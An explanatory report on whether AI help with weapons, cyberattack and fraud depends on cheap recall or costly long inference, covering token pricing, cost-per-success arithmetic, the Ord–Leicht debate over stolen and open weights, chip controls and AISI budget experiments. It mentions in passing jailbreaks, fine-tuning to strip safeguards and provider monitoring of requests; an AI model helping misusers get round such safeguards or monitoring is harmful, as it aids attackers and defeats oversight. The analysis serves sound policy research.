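# Whether AI help with weapons, cyberattack and fraud requires long and costly reasoning

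## What the question asks and how the cost of an answer is counted

People who mean harm can use a large language model, a computer program that continues text, as readily as anyone else. They may want to learn about a biological or chemical weapon, break into a computer network or defraud strangers. Some of this help may cost about a cent because the model can answer from what it learned in training, while other help may come only after the model has worked on a single problem for hours or days, at a price few people can pay. It is an open question how much of the danger comes from cheap help and how much from expensive help, and the answer may differ between weapons, cyberattack and fraud.

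Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means, such as the internet. Uplift is a different quantity from the computation used to produce an answer. A model that recites a textbook chapter gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if the recital takes a lot of computation, while one sentence that corrects a mistaken plan may give a great deal.

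### How a model produces an answer

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing nodes. During training, an algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable disk. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

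Running a trained model is called *inference*, and the computation it takes is *inference compute*. The model reads and writes in *tokens*, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into two phases. First, the model processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results for every token in it. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. Each additional token requires more computation, which is why providers charge by the token.

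Saying that the weights store a fact means that, after training, they can make the right words probable given the right prompt. The weights contain nothing like a file of facts that someone could open and search.

Developers can often get better results from the same model weights by using more inference compute, which is called *inference scaling*. This can be serial or parallel. In serial use, the model writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers, and each step can build on the one before. A *reasoning model* is trained to do this. In parallel use, the model makes many separate attempts, and a person or a program picks from the results.

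An *agent* is a model connected by software to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The software sends the model a task description, carries out any action specified in the output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on all of it. This loop may repeat dozens or hundreds of times, using more tokens each time. Testers usually set a *token budget*, the largest number of tokens the model may use on one attempt.

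### Prices, and why cached tokens are cheap

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token, so the cost of one attempt is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind, added together. Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, gives the price of its Claude Opus 5.5 model as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A 100-token question with a 500-token answer therefore costs about one cent.

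In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on eight models on 500 software-repair problems and found that they used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code. Most of those tokens are input, and most of the input is repeated, because in every round the model receives the entire history again, including instructions, earlier output and the contents of every file it has opened. If each round adds the same amount of text, the total input grows with the square of the number of rounds. For example, a run of 50 rounds that each add 4,000 tokens ends with a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model processes 5.1 million input tokens over the whole run.

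The provider can avoid redoing all that work by keeping the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reusing them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. It can then charge much less for these *cached* tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of caching in agents, puts the usual price of cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the ordinary price, and notes that agents suit caching well because their consecutive prompts share a long opening. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the ordinary price, or 20 cents per million cached tokens, plus a 25% surcharge on text that enters the cache for the first time. The input to the 50-round run would cost $20.40 without caching and about $2 with it.

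The savings from caching depend on how much of the bill is repeated input. Lumer and colleagues measured reductions of 41 to 80 per cent for research agents on four models. In a worked example on Anthropic's price list, caching lowers the cost of a one-hour coding session only from 58 cents to about 43, because more than half of the cost is output, which caching doesn't reduce. Bai and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached tokens were still the largest item in the dollar cost because there were so many of them. Even so, multiplying an agent's total token count by the list price for fresh input may overstate the bill several times over. Caching also saves computation for someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, and it needs only enough memory to hold the intermediate results.

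### A fact, a search, a long task

A misuser may want a model to provide a fact or an explanation, to search for a solution that nobody has written down, or to carry out a long task from beginning to end. Evaluators already test for these separately. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, distinguishes between sets of questions, longer written tasks that apply knowledge to a complex problem, and agent tasks in a simulated environment.

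Recalling a fact should take the least computation of any answer, and mostly it does, but it still takes some. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that a model has demonstrably stored but fails to produce when asked directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. With reasoning on, the share of questions that got at least one right answer was higher in every case, and in some it nearly doubled. Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced one model's chain of thought with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent.

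On that set, however, filler text helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, which would cost about four cents as Opus 5.5 output, and the benefit declined beyond that length. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions of fact, without web access, and gave them progressively more room to reason. For most of them, accuracy did not consistently improve. One model, o4-mini, wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens for almost the same score. The paper's explanation is that nobody can infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from general patterns. A little reasoning can help a model recall what its weights hold, which is consistent with the early gain from filler text, but if the weights hold no information about a fact, further computation on them cannot supply it.

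A model cannot have learned an unreported flaw in new software from its training, so it must search for one by proposing candidates, testing them and discarding most. The number of tokens this takes depends on how rare good candidates are, how well the model guesses where to look, and whether it has a way to test them. On a *checkable task*, the model can test its own work as it goes, for example by running code, so a wrong attempt wastes little besides tokens. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that extra inference helps most with objectively verifiable tasks and can also help with tasks of many steps.

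A long task is expensive because it takes many rounds, even if no single step is hard. Researchers study such tasks on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for testing multi-step attacks. They often express a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

Real projects will mix all of these, and so do some questions that look like plain recall. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 2024 and early 2025 by the cost of a correct answer. It concludes that large models without special training in reasoning gave the best value on knowledge questions, and reasoning models on difficult mathematics. Yet on the harder of its two knowledge tests, a set of graduate-level science questions, two reasoning models had the lowest costs. Expert science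 questions seem to require some reasoning as well as recall, which makes it harder to separate knowledge about a weapon from the reasoning needed to apply it.

### What a success costs

Models often fail, so the cost of an attempt has to be weighed against the chance that it succeeds. Let c be the average cost of an attempt and p the probability that it succeeds. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first success, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, because the user always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. Hence N = 1/p, and the expected cost of a success is c/p. For finished work, this *cost per success* is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Erol and colleagues point out that it is infinite when p is zero, because no amount of spending will get a model to do something it cannot do at all.

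To decide how much money to have ready, a user needs the chance of at least one success in k attempts, not an average. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In an invented example, a run costs $100 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so a success costs $1,000 on average.

| What the user wants | Runs | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly better than even chance of one success | 7 | $700 |
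| About a 90% chance of one success | 22 | $2,200 |
| About a 99% chance of one success | 44 | $4,400 |
| 10,000 successes | about 100,000 | about $10 million |

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and they can be badly wrong when that isn't true. A success rate of 10 per cent on a set of problems may mean that each problem is solved one time in ten, or that one problem in ten is solved every time and the others never are. In the second case, someone with a single target who makes 22 attempts still has only a 10 per cent chance of success, because every later attempt gives the same result as the first.

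The formulas also leave out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. If each check costs v, a success costs (c + v)/p. For code, v may be close to zero. If each check in the invented example required $1,000 of laboratory work, a success would cost $11,000, and cheaper tokens would barely reduce that.

A longer run also does not reliably raise p. When Bai and colleagues had the same agent attempt the same problem four times, accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off. The runs that used the most tokens showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A larger budget may still help, since a run may grow long because the agent is already stuck, but the number of tokens used is a poor measure of progress.

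### Costly for whom

A person who needs only one success risks a few thousand dollars, which many individuals could raise, and can stop as soon as a run succeeds. A group that needs a steady flow of successes, as in the last row of the table, has a continuing but more predictable expense. Over 10,000 successes, the total would typically differ from $10 million by about one per cent. Such a group has to earn more from each success than the success costs. A fraud that brings in $200 per victim loses money at $1,000 per success, however capable the model is. That comparison may not matter at all to someone who wants a single weapon or a single break-in.

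"Costly" can therefore mean costly for one user or costly in total. A high total limits misuse only when a single actor has to pay it. If 10,000 unconnected people each want one success, they also spend about $10 million between them, but none of them has to spend more than a few thousand dollars.

The cost of a successful answer also depends on the user's skill. An expert can divide a task into parts that a model handles well, notice early that a run is failing and tell the working result from the other 21, while a novice may get the same 22 outputs and not know which one works. The cost per success can therefore be much lower for an expert, even if the model gives a novice more uplift, because the expert could have done much of the work without it. AISI measured uplift to novices by comparing non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols with the help of leading models against a group that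 had only the internet. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the models. Experts may mostly save time, since a model can draft in seconds a protocol that takes a specialist several hours. More people could do harm if models help novices, and the smaller group of experts, who are already capable, could attempt more.

### Weights and chips

These costs affect the choice between guarding models and controlling hardware. If the dangerous help takes a few thousand tokens, a thief who copies the weights, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model of the same ability, needs only enough hardware to run one copy for a short while. Limits on the sale of advanced chips would do little to stop them, so protection would depend mainly on keeping such weights out of circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall weights after release and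 that users can more easily remove their safeguards. If each success instead takes millions of dollars' worth of inference, the weights alone are of little use, and export controls on chips, or rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers, could hold back someone who already has them. Ord expects heavy inference to make stolen weights somewhat less valuable, except to a thief who needs only a few answers. A paying customer of a commercial model needs only money and a way past the provider's safeguards, but a long, expensive run gives the provider more chances to notice what the customer is doing.

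## Two opposed answers: costly inference limits misuse, or a few answers are enough

In late 2024 OpenAI announced two reasoning models, o1 and o3, whose test scores kept rising as they used more inference compute. Some writers on AI policy concluded that the most dangerous help would become too expensive for most people who wanted it. The same development can also support the opposite conclusion, because someone who needs only a few answers can spend heavily on each and may get them from models that would otherwise be too weak. Toby Ord has made both arguments, and both appear in his October 2025 report.

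### Why running costs might keep misusers out

In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the malicious actors threat models usually describe, such as extortionists and non-state groups, have little money. They would run a free model on their own computers or query a copy whose safeguards no longer work, but they generally wouldn't spend much on AI infrastructure. If the best results require long inference, they would have to buy it from one of the few companies with enough chips. Those companies are fairly good at stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), face liability and regulation, and have strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

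Costly inference creates two obstacles to misuse, price and supervision, and supervision could still be an obstacle when price is not. Someone with $10,000 to spend on misuse must still send the work through a company's servers, where the company can monitor it, unless an open-weight model can do it.

The argument about weights comes from Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay published that February. He supposes that developers stop increasing training compute at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the inference compute used on each task grows a hundredfold. A thief who copies the weights saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, but still pays the full cost of running it. At anything like commercial scale, running the model will cost the thief much more than training it would have.

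Open weights lose value in the same way. The developer pays once for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and every later user benefits. But each user has to pay for inference on every task. Ord described this as "bring your own compute" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips complete one-hundredth as many tasks.

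*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that terrorists who stole a leading model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it. The post mentions that o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 per problem on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. It concedes that theft might become easier, because a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one and is easier to smuggle out of a data centre.

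A more recent version of the argument is based on model size. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so the risk is mainly that open release helps malicious actors who are well resourced. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to remove its safeguards. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models and has an interest in releasing them, but the observation is plausible. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, also notes that users of open weights pay for compute, engineering, maintenance and checking instead of a provider's fees. A cheap model can cost more in total than an expensive one if it produces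 more false leads.

### Why a few answers might be enough

Ord's October report makes an exception for a thief who doesn't need to run the model at scale and may want high performance on only a few tasks, "such as acquiring information needed to access chemical or biological weapons". Inference scaling helps this thief because more models can then reach the necessary level.

The mechanism is substitution. Ord reports that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. His February essay gives a rule of thumb:

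effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. If a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference on one problem, that is an increase of four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The rule yields 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so on that problem the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, roughly 630 times as much compute. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the developer's model doesn't reach.

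The cost to a single user may be modest. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens costs two cents at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. Using 10,000 times as much inference would cost $200, and 100,000 times as much would cost $2,000. These sums leave out repeated input, which raises an agent's bill, but a small open-weight model would probably cost less per token than Opus.

A single expensive answer matters most if some results appear only above a certain level of spending. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reply to Ord on LessWrong, makes this point about research. When performance grows only with the logarithm of spending, few customers will pay for the highest settings, but that wouldn't matter if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The writer doesn't know whether such thresholds exist.

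### What Ord changed between February and October

In the abstract of his February essay, Ord predicted that rapid growth of inference in deployment would "lower the importance of open-weight models". In the October abstract he changed this to "somewhat lower", and he also added "somewhat" to the headings on stolen weights and on open weights. He softened other claims too. In February he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds, and in October that it would "potentially undermine" such governance.

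In October, Ord added an exception to his passages on stolen weights and open weights. He had already warned in the February essay, when discussing training-compute thresholds, that someone might scale up inference by a factor such as 100,000 for "a small number of important tasks" and suddenly operate at the level of a better model. He did not connect this with weapons or theft then. His February argument about theft also depended on how much the thief used the model, since running costs exceed the value of the stolen training only with heavy use. The October exception applies the earlier warning to stolen and open weights.

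Ord came close to agreeing with them in the 80,000 Hours interview about the February essay. He suggested, though he said he was unsure, that people might "soup up" small sets of weights, perhaps ones already public, by adding compute, which could make proliferation worse. He was thinking of an actor with a lot of compute, who could perhaps have trained a model anyway. The misuser in the October report is more worrying because a person with few tasks needs little compute in total.

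Forethought's edition of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes an appendix with a formula that shows how both arguments can be right. The total compute that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, P the compute for later stages of training, d the number of questions that people ask the model and I the number of tokens per answer. With Forethought's rough values for a GPT-4-level model, a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, deployment overtakes pre-training after ten billion questions. A thief pays only the last term. If d is in the billions, multiplying I by 100 is ruinous. If d is ten, it hardly matters.

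The appendix adds that a developer could generate trillions of tokens for one question before its overall compute budget changed appreciably. One trillion output tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost $20 million. Although a large developer might not notice that expense, almost no criminal has that much money.

### Does one success cost more than the misuser can pay?

High prices stop a misuser only if one success costs more than the misuser's budget, and the cost of serving the public is poor evidence of that. Suppose a company answers a billion questions a day at two cents each, or $20 million a day. If every answer took 100 times as much inference, the company would spend $2 billion a day and have to raise its prices or ration its service, but a customer with one question would pay only $2.

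The $3,000 puzzle in the LessWrong post has the same weakness. That is an absurd price for a problem that, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, a person would solve for less than $5, but many individuals could pay it once. The post's conclusion is much more convincing for a project that needs 1,000 such answers, which would cost $3 million.

Long inference doesn't always require a large cluster. Large clusters let a company serve many people at once and answer them quickly, but a patient user can run one copy of a model for weeks. Assuming a speed of 100 tokens a second, that copy produces 8.6 million tokens a day and reaches 100 million in less than 12 days. The user still needs enough memory to hold the model, so the obstacle that Tse and colleagues describe remains for the largest models, but it doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

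Leicht's premise that misusers are poor also needs more care. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit. He proposes that, before testing a model, they specify an attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A lone extortionist and a state weapons programme differ on all of these. A price of $50,000 per success might exclude the extortionist but would be trivial for the state.

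Some researchers think that price no longer matters at all. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the resource barrier has "collapsed" because people can download open weights, run capable models on consumer devices and rent better ones cheaply. The survey cites a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and its example is an attacker who writes tailored phishing messages to many recipients. This is good evidence about short texts but little evidence about a task that takes a billion tokens, which may still be expensive at a low price per token.

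### Can more inference give the misuser what is missing?

The second argument fails if no affordable amount of inference gets the model to succeed. Ord writes that current techniques often reach plateaus that no amount of additional compute can exceed. In February he thought a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the inference might be unable to make good use of most of it. The rule of thumb with the factor of 0.7 therefore holds only over a limited range, and the jump from 10^24 to 10^26.8 FLOP may be near or beyond the end of that range.

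Developers also can't simply make a model reason for longer. Ord told 80,000 Hours that when they try to make a chain of thought ten times longer, the model becomes incoherent unless they put a lot of effort into further training. Someone misusing an old set of weights would have to do this training, wait for someone else to do it, or make many short attempts in parallel. In a reply to the LessWrong post, the writer Gwern compared search at inference time to a stimulant, because it raises a score at once but soon stops helping. He argued that if search alone were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) similarly predicts diminishing returns if inference merely multiplies the effect of training compute, although it notes that very large amounts of inference might work differently.

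Ord's weapons example also fits his mechanism rather badly, because he says extra inference helps most with tasks whose results can be checked. Providing information about a weapon depends partly on recall, where Zhao and colleagues found little consistent benefit from longer reasoning, and partly on judgement that only laboratory work can confirm. A second reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* points out that search gets harder as the means of checking becomes less reliable. An unknown software flaw would have been a better example on these grounds. Extra inference might still help with weapons, since difficult science questions seem to need reasoning as well as memory, but that is an empirical question the October report does not investigate.

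Even a correct answer helps only someone who was held up by not having it. A misuser who has a sound plan but lacks materials or laboratory skill gains almost nothing from a better plan, however much reasoning it took to produce.

### What follows for weights, releases and chips

If running costs keep misusers out, developers can worry somewhat less about theft by poor groups, but not about theft by states. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from the end of 2024, Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND notes that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Whoever steals the file skips the training, which would greatly benefit a state that already has chips for inference.

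If a few answers are enough for misuse, weaker models must also be secured, because a thief could improve them to the level needed for one task. It is too late to secure many of these models because their weights are already public.

Leicht is more cautious about releasing weights than his main argument might suggest. He expects costs to fall enough that misusers will soon be able to run capable models on their own, so he calls the relief momentary. He worries that legislators will write broad exemptions for open-source models while misuse looks expensive, and will then be too slow to remove them. Developers have a harder problem, because they cannot recall weights at all. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models set more conservative capability thresholds for further precautions than developers of closed models do, even though they think that mostly well-resourced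 actors can exploit the largest models. High running costs at the time of release are a weak reason to release a dangerous model if those costs will fall and the release is permanent.

The second view implies that developers should test models with a lot of inference before release. Ord suggests that regulators rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available to users and run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. He cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched the reported performance of o1 although its developer trained it with only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposal works for a company that controls its own servers, but nobody can declare a maximum for open weights because each user decides how long to run them. Caparelli Piochi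 accepts that disclosure in the model's documentation would have to replace the declared maximum. A tester of open weights must therefore choose a budget by deciding which misusers to worry about, and Zhang's list of attributes would help with that decision.

People who agree that inference will be expensive still disagree about chip policy. Heim thinks longer answers strengthen the case for export controls, because a question that occupies a chip for ten seconds instead of one leaves less capacity for everyone else. Leicht expects governments could prevent some misuse for a while by watching the few large clusters, but fears they would keep the surveillance powers after the benefit had gone. Ord thinks know-your-customer rules, data-centre monitoring and export controls will probably become less effective, because inference, unlike training, can run in many places at once. In the interview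 he was more hopeful about rules for cloud companies.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Export controls limit how many chips a country has, and so how much total inference its companies and government can do. They barely affect someone who needs $2,000 worth of inference. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if one user scaled up a single task a millionfold, the task would use as much compute as a million ordinary users, which is still little compared with the original training, so an authority that only adds up compute might miss it. At 1,000 tokens per ordinary answer, this is a billion tokens, or $20,000 at the Opus price. An agency that counts chips probably could not detect such a run, but a provider could notice it by reading its customers' requests.

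### The facts in dispute

The disagreement is mostly about facts, first of all about what the misuser lacks. An explanation is cheap to generate, while a long search or weeks of work inside a computer network may be expensive, and no amount of inference can supply missing materials or manual skill. The two arguments usually concern different cases. Leicht writes about top-tier output in general, while Ord's exception is about information.

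People also disagree about how the success rate grows as a model uses more tokens. In an invented example, a run that costs $1 succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 percentage points.

| Cost of one run | Chance of success | Cost per success if checking is free | Cost per success if each check costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $10 | $10,010 |
| $10 | 20% | $50 | $5,050 |
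| $100 | 30% | $333 | $3,667 |
| $1,000 | 40% | $2,500 | $5,000 |

If checks are free and attempts are independent, the user should make many $1 runs and has no reason to buy long ones. If checks are expensive, a $100 run is best, and most of the bill is for checking. Long inference is necessary only if short runs never succeed. If runs at the three cheaper budgets always failed, the user would have to pay $2,500 per success, even with free checks. Expensive inference protects the public if this kind of threshold is more than misusers can pay. Otherwise, it gives them a new opportunity. Telling which case applies requires measurements of the same task at several budgets, not just the price of tokens.

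The number of successes needed is fairly clear for a single break-in or a fraud business, but weapons are harder to classify. Someone who wants only one weapon may still need hundreds of correct intermediate results to make it. The number of successes needed would then be closer to a fraud business's than Ord's phrase about a small number of tasks suggests.

Finally, nobody knows how long the price will stay high. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of these rates, a success that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,400 in three years. Ord told 80,000 Hours that prices will eventually stop falling, at a level that might still be too high for most tasks.

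One reason for the decline is that developers can use expensive inference to train the next model. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind let the program search through thousands of positions before each move, trained it to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process. The final version had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without search, which is professional strength. Ord notes that, as far as outsiders can see, developers have not yet made language models improve repeatedly in this way. If they do, much of what costs thousands of dollars in inference will be built into the weights of a later model. Someone with only the old weights would still benefit from cheaper chips and better software for running them, but would get the other gains only if someone released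 the new weights or lost control of them.

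## A third answer: the length of the task sets the cost

Arguments about costly inference usually concern a user who spends more and more on one task of fixed size, such as a puzzle or a question about a weapon. But agents also use more tokens because people now give them bigger jobs. If bigger jobs explain most of the rise in spending, the price of AI help depends mainly on how much skilled work the user wants done. A phishing email would stay cheap, while an intrusion that takes a skilled team a month would be expensive, though perhaps still much cheaper than paying the team.

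### Larger tasks, or more spending on the same task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has published graphs in which the time horizons of the best models grow exponentially over seven years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that these graphs leave out what the work costs. If costs grow faster than horizons, each new model can do longer tasks but competes less well with human labour.

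Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with Ord about how to interpret the higher costs. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a blog post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, he uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising a model's cost relative to what a human would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $50 an hour and a model does a one-hour job for $2. If the model does a ten-hour job for $20, it still costs 4 per cent of what the person would charge. By Greenblatt's definition, the higher cost comes from the longer task and doesn't count as inference scaling. If instead a model could do some one-hour job only after $20 of inference, the fraction would be 40 per cent, and its ability to do the job would be due to inference scaling. Gains from inference scaling soon run out, because another tenfold increase would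 make the model four times as expensive as the person. Gains in task length don't have this limit if the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the person's.

Greenblatt illustrates this with curves that plot the budget for a task against the longest task a human or model completes half the time, both on logarithmic scales. He invented the data to show what he expects, so the curves are a hypothesis. The human line is straight by definition, since twice the money buys twice the hours. A model's curve starts roughly parallel to it, then flattens as the tasks exceed what the model can handle. A better model's curve is shifted slightly towards lower budgets and stays straight for longer.

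More inference may still help after the bend. Greenblatt guesses that where answers are easy to check, each doubling of the time horizon takes eight times the compute over a long stretch. A task eight times as long would then need 512 times the compute, compared with eight times on the straight part. Someone using a weak open-weight model for a long task would face this steeper increase.

He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models that did longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader of the post proposed testing this by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

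The evidence for the bend is better than the evidence for the exact slopes. METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than humans' and considers this accurate for most tasks today. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems that software can score. Runs this long need *compaction*, in which the model replaces the older part of its history with a summary. After the first few compactions, the agents improved no faster than they would have by starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. Such repeated sampling adds the same number of rating points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whereas expert human programmers gained more from each successive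 increase.

Results also depend on how a user divides the budget. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. On the usual chess Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 82 and 89 per cent of comparisons. A state agency with a large budget may therefore reach a point where it gets more from hiring people than from buying tokens, while a small group stays in the range where agents are better value.

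### What AISI found at larger budgets

AISI tested how far larger token budgets help across several fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Every run used the same simple agent software and had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The software compacted the running text when it passed 130,000 tokens.

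Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs. In five runs the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

The paper compares the results with what the same runs had achieved by the point where published tests usually stop.

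| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual upper budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
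| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains look tiny because testers already use large budgets for software. AISI's summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, instead measures gains from a baseline of 1 million tokens. Increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent, and increasing it to up to 5 million raised performance on academic questions by about 22 per cent. These must be relative increases, since 22 percentage points would exceed the total gain on Humanity's Last Exam in the table. The gains also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems.

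The paper adds earlier AISI data on two cyber benchmarks, where most models were still improving at 50 or 100 million tokens.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large raised them very little. The benchmark consists of medical conversations, which a grading model scores against criteria that physicians wrote. Of the five benchmarks, it is probably the closest to advice on practical biology, because the model has no tools and no way to test its answer.

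The plateau applies to single long runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs, the share of conversations with at least one answer above a fixed quality bar rose from 50 to 78 per cent. The models could sometimes give better answers, but continuing a single run did not reliably produce them. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the plateau may come partly from the grading model or the agent software, so it is weak evidence that medical questions cannot benefit from long reasoning.

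Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not solve at all, and by succeeding more consistently. On four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, they also used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve. This fits Greenblatt's view that a better model extends the straight part of the curve more than it lowers the cost of tasks that models could already do.

### Why checkable tasks gain most

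Extra attempts are worth paying for only if someone can recognise a good one. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a batch of ten contains at least one right answer 89 per cent of the time. A programmer who can test all ten will find it, but someone who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random pays ten times as much and still has a 20 per cent chance of being right.

Checking matters even more in a long task. If a job has 50 steps, each step works 98 per cent of the time and nobody notices failures, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.98^50, or 36 per cent. If the agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, each step fails only 0.04 per cent of the time and the whole job succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The retries add about 2 per cent to the number of steps. Real failures are less independent than this, but the example shows why feedback can greatly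 raise the success rate with a modest increase in tokens.

AISI's results support the same conclusion. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software indicated whether an answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Even the smaller gain overstates the models' improvement, because a run counted as a success if any answer in it was right. When the team scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

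When answers can be checked perfectly, a model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if it makes enough attempts. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding contests. It solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15 per cent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 per cent with a million. According to another study METR quotes, common ways of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred samples when there is no automatic check.

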